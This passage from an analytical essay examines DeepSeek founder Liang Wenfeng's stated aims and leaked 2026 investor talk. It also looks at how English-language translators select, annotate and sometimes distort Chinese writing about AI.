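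The record on original research is more disputed. Waves reported that V2's new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, cut memory use to 5–13 per cent of the usual method's. But Fortune reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If true, they would weaken Liang's claim to originality but not refute it, because a lab can invent a new design and still copy a competitor's answers.

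Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that a shortage of computing power had forced the company to focus on "fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune (2026). Despite this focus, Moonshot charges more than DeepSeek. Its Kimi K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet when it came out, though it cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

MiniMax had no keynote speaker at AGI-Next, but as a listed company it has to publish accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that it made $79 million in revenue in 2025, 70 per cent of it abroad, and an adjusted net loss of $250 million, more than three times its revenue. The company was spending heavily on growth, but these figures don't show whether its founder is after AGI or a bigger market.

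Another common aim is independence from American chips. Liang expects everyone to see within a year that the software for Chinese chips works, which would leave production capacity as the only obstacle. The best guess of Epoch AI, a research group that studied 1,604 Chinese AI job postings, is that Chinese labs often run models on domestic chips but so far rarely use them for the main training of large ones. Zhipu did train an image model entirely on domestic chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models.

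### Conviction and audience

ChinaTalk concluded from the leaked transcript that Liang sincerely holds an unusual and personal view of the world. The best evidence is that he put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the 2026 round, about 40 per cent of the total. He also told investors in private what he had told journalists, that AGI comes before profit, although they might have preferred to hear the opposite. Telling them this carried little risk, however, because over a hundred institutions were involved in the financing, according to Liu.

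The message also helps with recruitment. In 2024 Liang said that the hardest problems attract the best people and that open release earns a company respect among engineers. He told the investors that his only core interest was keeping the team together, and Liu reports that the deal's firmest condition was that investors not poach staff. But researchers would soon notice if AGI were only a recruiting slogan. Liang also says assigned work should take up no more than half their time, with the rest free for their own ideas, which would be an expensive policy for a company that didn't believe in the research.

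Officials are another possible audience. Liang was a guest at a government symposium in January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report. Readers disagree about how far his aims are national. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* finds little sign in the interviews that he wants to be a national poster child. In a Bloomberg podcast that NDTV transcribed, the reporter Saritha Rai, whose team had spoken to dozens of people, said he had taken on DeepSeek as a "mission to establish China in AI". The 2024 interview partly supports both views. Liang says Chinese AI can't follow forever, but he also credits Western engineers with decades of progress that China used without contributing, and wants China to start contributing.

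The leaked remarks are ill suited to an official audience. The passages that spread fastest were about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Liang also says the government won't give him a cent. In the Chinese, he is explaining why DeepSeek, unlike the research centre Bell Labs, has to make money, though ChinaTalk takes him to mean that the government won't give him a cent if the company fails. A state AI fund did put 1 billion yuan into the funding round, about 2 per cent, but as an investment rather than a grant.

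### What they say about risk

Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, spoke most fully about risk at AGI-Next. He said companies must consider governance and alignment, meaning whether AI systems share human goals and values. But because humans can be greedy and deceptive, he doubted they were a high enough standard for machines to match. He thought it was most important to govern researchers and users. He said people fear conscious machines most, but company leaders may not need to think that far ahead.

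Yang Zhilin said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization, and that fear must not stop progress. But he was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's own chatbot, and ChinaTalk gives only a brief summary of his talk. Other speakers may also have discussed risk in the half of the transcript that ChinaTalk cut.

Liang's four-hour talk is a better test because a long Chinese text of it exists. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never come up. Liang treats self-improving AI as a convenience that could build the robots and save his staff the work. The closest he comes to discussing safety is when he calls hallucination, where models make things up, a product issue and not a priority, and none of the investors asked him about more serious problems.

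## What translation has added to English-language understanding of Chinese AI

English readers get Chinese writing about AI from newsletters, a university research centre, forum volunteers and a few bilingual writers such as Fu. These translators differ in what they choose, how much of it they keep and how much they explain.

### Who translates what

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes the newsletter ChinAI, which comes out most weeks. In *Long Quan and the early wave of Chinese Computer Vision researchers*, he explains that all readers get the same issues and those who can afford to pay do so. Ding assumes that the people who know most about many questions in Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese, so he draws on government departments, think tanks, the press and independent online writers. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government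 in New AI Companion Regs*, he condenses an article by Chen He on draft rules for AI companions, quotes the important lines and explains that "separate consent" means more than a default setting that permits data use.

ChinaTalk translated the 2024 Liang interview in full, adding bracketed notes and an introduction arguing that the company mattered. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also publishes full translations but adds less opinion. Its translation *Mu-ming Poo*, a newspaper interview with a senior brain scientist, has a short abstract, a link to an archived copy of the Chinese original, and the full English text as a PDF.

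Cosmia Nebula, who translated both Liang interviews for the forum LessWrong, used notes to correct the source text as well as explain it. The Chinese journalists had translated English praise for DeepSeek into Chinese, and ChinaTalk translated some of it back. In ChinaTalk's introduction, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits DeepSeek with hiring "a group of unfathomable geniuses". Nebula's version of the 暗涌Waves article restores Clark's original words, which praised a particular engineering skill. He wrote that DeepSeek had hired "some of those inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA", Nvidia's software for programming its chips. An analyst's remark that DeepSeek's V2 paper was probably the year's best for "information and details shared" also lost its qualification when it was translated into Chinese and back.

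How soon a translation appears depends more on when a translator notices the text than on how long the work takes. Fu published her Huawei summary in two days. In January 2025, ChinaTalk also took only two days to translate notes from a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek, but its translation of the Liang interview came 19 weeks after the original.

### DeepSeek before the shock

暗涌Waves published that interview on 17 July 2024. ChinaTalk published its translation on 27 November and a piece on the 2023 interview on 9 December. By the end of the year, the translation had some readers outside the field. ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a post on a small technology blog, discussed it.

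DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and technology shares fell around the world a week later. On 27 January CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international arm, ran its own translated excerpts from the two interviews. The next day Reuters published the profile that Fidelity carries, which relies heavily on quotations from the interviews. *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025), published on 29 January, said Liang had been relatively unknown until the week before. ChinaTalk's translation had been online for two months by then.

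Readers of the translation knew in November that DeepSeek wanted AGI, gave its models away, had started a price war by making them cheaper to run, and hired young graduates of Chinese universities. ChinaTalk's introduction called it "the Chinese AI lab to watch". At least one reader, a former ChinaTalk guest, changed their mind. In a comment on the site, the guest recalled predicting in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, partly because complying with regulation took so much effort. The guest now thought the culture had changed, citing Liang's stated aim of AGI and his preference for people who cared more about hard problems than money.

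Readers couldn't have learned from the interview how good R1 would be, since DeepSeek had not finished it, or that investors would panic. Knowing Chinese might not have helped them much either. ChinaTalk wrote in January 2025 that people in China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December. That seems overstated, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all cut prices in response to DeepSeek in May 2024. But it suggests that choosing the interview took as much judgement as translating it.

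Nor could readers have learned how much computing power DeepSeek had, which became the main dispute after the shock. ChinaTalk's introduction set the 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that DeepSeek acknowledged against an analyst's guess of 50,000 of the newer Hopper generation, and called the difference "orders of magnitude". If each Hopper chip does about three times the work of an A100, the ratio is

(50,000 × 3) ÷ 10,000 = 15,

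or one order of magnitude. Participants in the closed-door discussion rejected the figure of 50,000 and thought DeepSeek might have 3,000 Hopper chips besides its A100s. That comes to 19,000 A100 equivalents, about an eighth of the analyst's figure. In the leaked 2026 talk, according to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Liang gave a figure of about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips. If that is right, the guess of 50,000 was probably too high, unless many of them were the weaker Hopper chips that Nvidia made for China.

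### Theories that kept changing

In 2023 Fu published the essay "The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI". By then, English-language ideas about Chinese data had changed. Ding disputes the popular theory that China has the most people, therefore the most data, and therefore an advantage in AI. He calls the slogan behind it, "data is the new oil", a myth. In an interview with McKinsey, he points out that data is useful only for particular applications, so having the most mobile phone users doesn't help with self-driving cars.

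After chatbots arrived, data became a reason given for China falling behind. An English-language press article, reposted on two websites as *The Sino-American tech race* and as Law in Action's *Why China Lags Behind in Artificial Intelligence*, lists data first among three reasons for China's weak showing in generative AI. It reports that 56 per cent of websites are in English and 1.5 per cent in Chinese. It then credits Fu, "of Stanford University", with the point that Chinese people use the internet mainly through apps such as WeChat and Weibo, which are "walled gardens".

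Her point explains why good Chinese text is hard to collect, but it explains the whole lag less well. Chinese labs can also train on the English web, and WeChat text matters little for mathematics and code, which Liang called natural testing grounds for AGI. But her point applies directly to translators. ChinaTalk's source for the Liang interview was a WeChat article, which a foreigner searching the open web could easily have missed.

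Another explanation, which Ding offered in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* in 2023, is that Chinese labs must meet commercial targets, so they follow others' research and seldom lead. Liang said much the same of Chinese companies a year later but presented DeepSeek as the exception. By 2026, Liang's explanation for the gap was computing power. In the Huxiu summary, he puts DeepSeek an order of magnitude behind the leading Americans and attributes even the difference in talent to Chinese researchers having fewer chances to run experiments. The chip shortage is real, but Liang also has a reason to favor this explanation because he is raising money to buy chips.

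### What translators leave out

The choice of what to translate can mislead readers even when every translation is accurate. Suppose that Chinese founders give 100 interviews in a year and talk seriously about AGI in ten of them. Translators choose five of those ten because they are exciting, and nine of the other 90. AGI then features in 36 per cent of the translated interviews, compared with 10 per cent of the originals. These numbers are invented, but the Liang interview may well mislead readers in this way, since Waves itself presented him as unlike the founders of the six other large-model start-ups.

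Translating more of the dull material would help, and so would telling readers how unusual a text is. The introduction to Sinification's *China’s AI Moment*, a translation of a speech by the international relations scholar Di Dongsheng, warns that his "China-first" style stands out in a field where writers usually prefer pious language, and that few Chinese scholars would openly call industrial competition a zero-sum game. A translator can write such a warning in a sentence or two, but only after reading many speeches that nobody has translated.

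Readers of a translation also miss the debate that the original text was part of. UTS complained in 2025 that foreigners were so focused on national security and American share prices that they had mostly missed how DeepSeek might change Chinese science. CSET's translation of the Poo interview gives readers some of that domestic debate. Poo wants scholarships modelled on DeepSeek's small, loosely supervised teams. But he denies that R1 is an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1" and praises it as development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed. Liang had hoped to disprove the belief that Americans invent and the Chinese apply. Poo, who admires DeepSeek, used its success to argue that applying things well may matter more than inventing them, a view that someone who had read only the Liang interview would not have expected.

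English versions sometimes change the setting of a remark. Fortune (2026) quoted Liang as saying "We generally don't work overtime" in a session "with staff", and credited the transcript to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). That outlet's Chinese article makes clear that Liang was speaking to investors, although its headline, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, describes an "internal exchange". The audience affects how credible the remark is, because employees would know at once if it were false, while investors might take it as part of the pitch.

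### Censors and translators' politics

Chinese sources can disappear before anyone translates them. The Star's *Reports questioning strong China growth deleted from WeChat* (2022) describes how posts in which at least two well-known economists questioned official growth figures vanished within a day or so. Software has since made such removals easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, images and video and can block material before it spreads. It also describes an "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses speech, the less useful data it has for training its censorship systems. Translators have a similar problem, because self-censorship leaves them less to translate.

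ChinaTalk and CSET both link to saved copies of their sources, which keeps a published text available if the original is deleted but doesn't prevent self-censorship. The leaked talk is a rare case where a founder's private remarks can be compared with his published interviews. Liang's main aims were the same in both, so fear of censors probably hadn't distorted the interviews much. But he is only one founder. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after his remarks spread, so others may have concluded that speaking candidly is risky.

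Translators sometimes add their own opinions too. MR Online introduces its version of the Liang interview as news of an "Eastern-led revolution". ChinaTalk's notes are less partisan, but one uses a young DeepSeek researcher's invention to support the newsletter's earlier argument that a smart, ambitious person in their twenties can advance AI without long experience. Putting such comments in brackets at least lets readers ignore them. Bias in the choice of excerpts is harder to spot. The best check is a full translation by someone else, and English readers have several of the Liang interviews.

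### What machines leave to people

The leaked talk ran to 34,000 Chinese characters (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). A translator working at 4,000 characters a day would have needed more than eight working days, but The Low Down published English extracts the day after the transcript began to circulate. Sinocism published an edited Claude translation beside the Chinese, so bilingual readers could check it. The *South China Morning Post* covered the leak on 26 July, within days of its spreading in China (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), whereas the 2024 interview had taken six months to reach most of the English-language press. Software explains only part of this speed, because by 2026 Liang was famous and reporters were waiting for anything he said.

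By January 2025, ChinaTalk was already dividing translation between machines and people. It machine-translated 31 technical points from the closed-door discussion, labelled them as such, and handled the rest itself. People also made mistakes in the same post, dating Liang's second interview to November 2024, which is the month ChinaTalk translated it, and describing Huanfang as "another quantitative investment company" that Liang founded. Huanfang is the Chinese name of High-Flyer, so an English reader who doesn't know the company would count two hedge funds where there is one.

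Easy translation also helps doubtful sources spread. Speech recognition software produced the 42-page Chinese PDF of Liang's talk, and AI then tidied the text without marking who was speaking. In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, 姚 (2026) looked for the original recording and found none online. 姚 noticed that people trusted the transcript largely because it sounded like Liang, who had described enormous goals in earlier interviews while playing down himself and his company. But anyone with those interviews and a good language model could imitate his style.

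李 and 温 asked an institution that had invested in DeepSeek about the transcript, a check that translation software could not have made for them. The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine, while DeepSeek did not reply. An investor's general confirmation doesn't establish that every figure in a transcript of nearly four hours is correct, and Huxiu published its copy with a warning that names, numbers and wording might be wrong.
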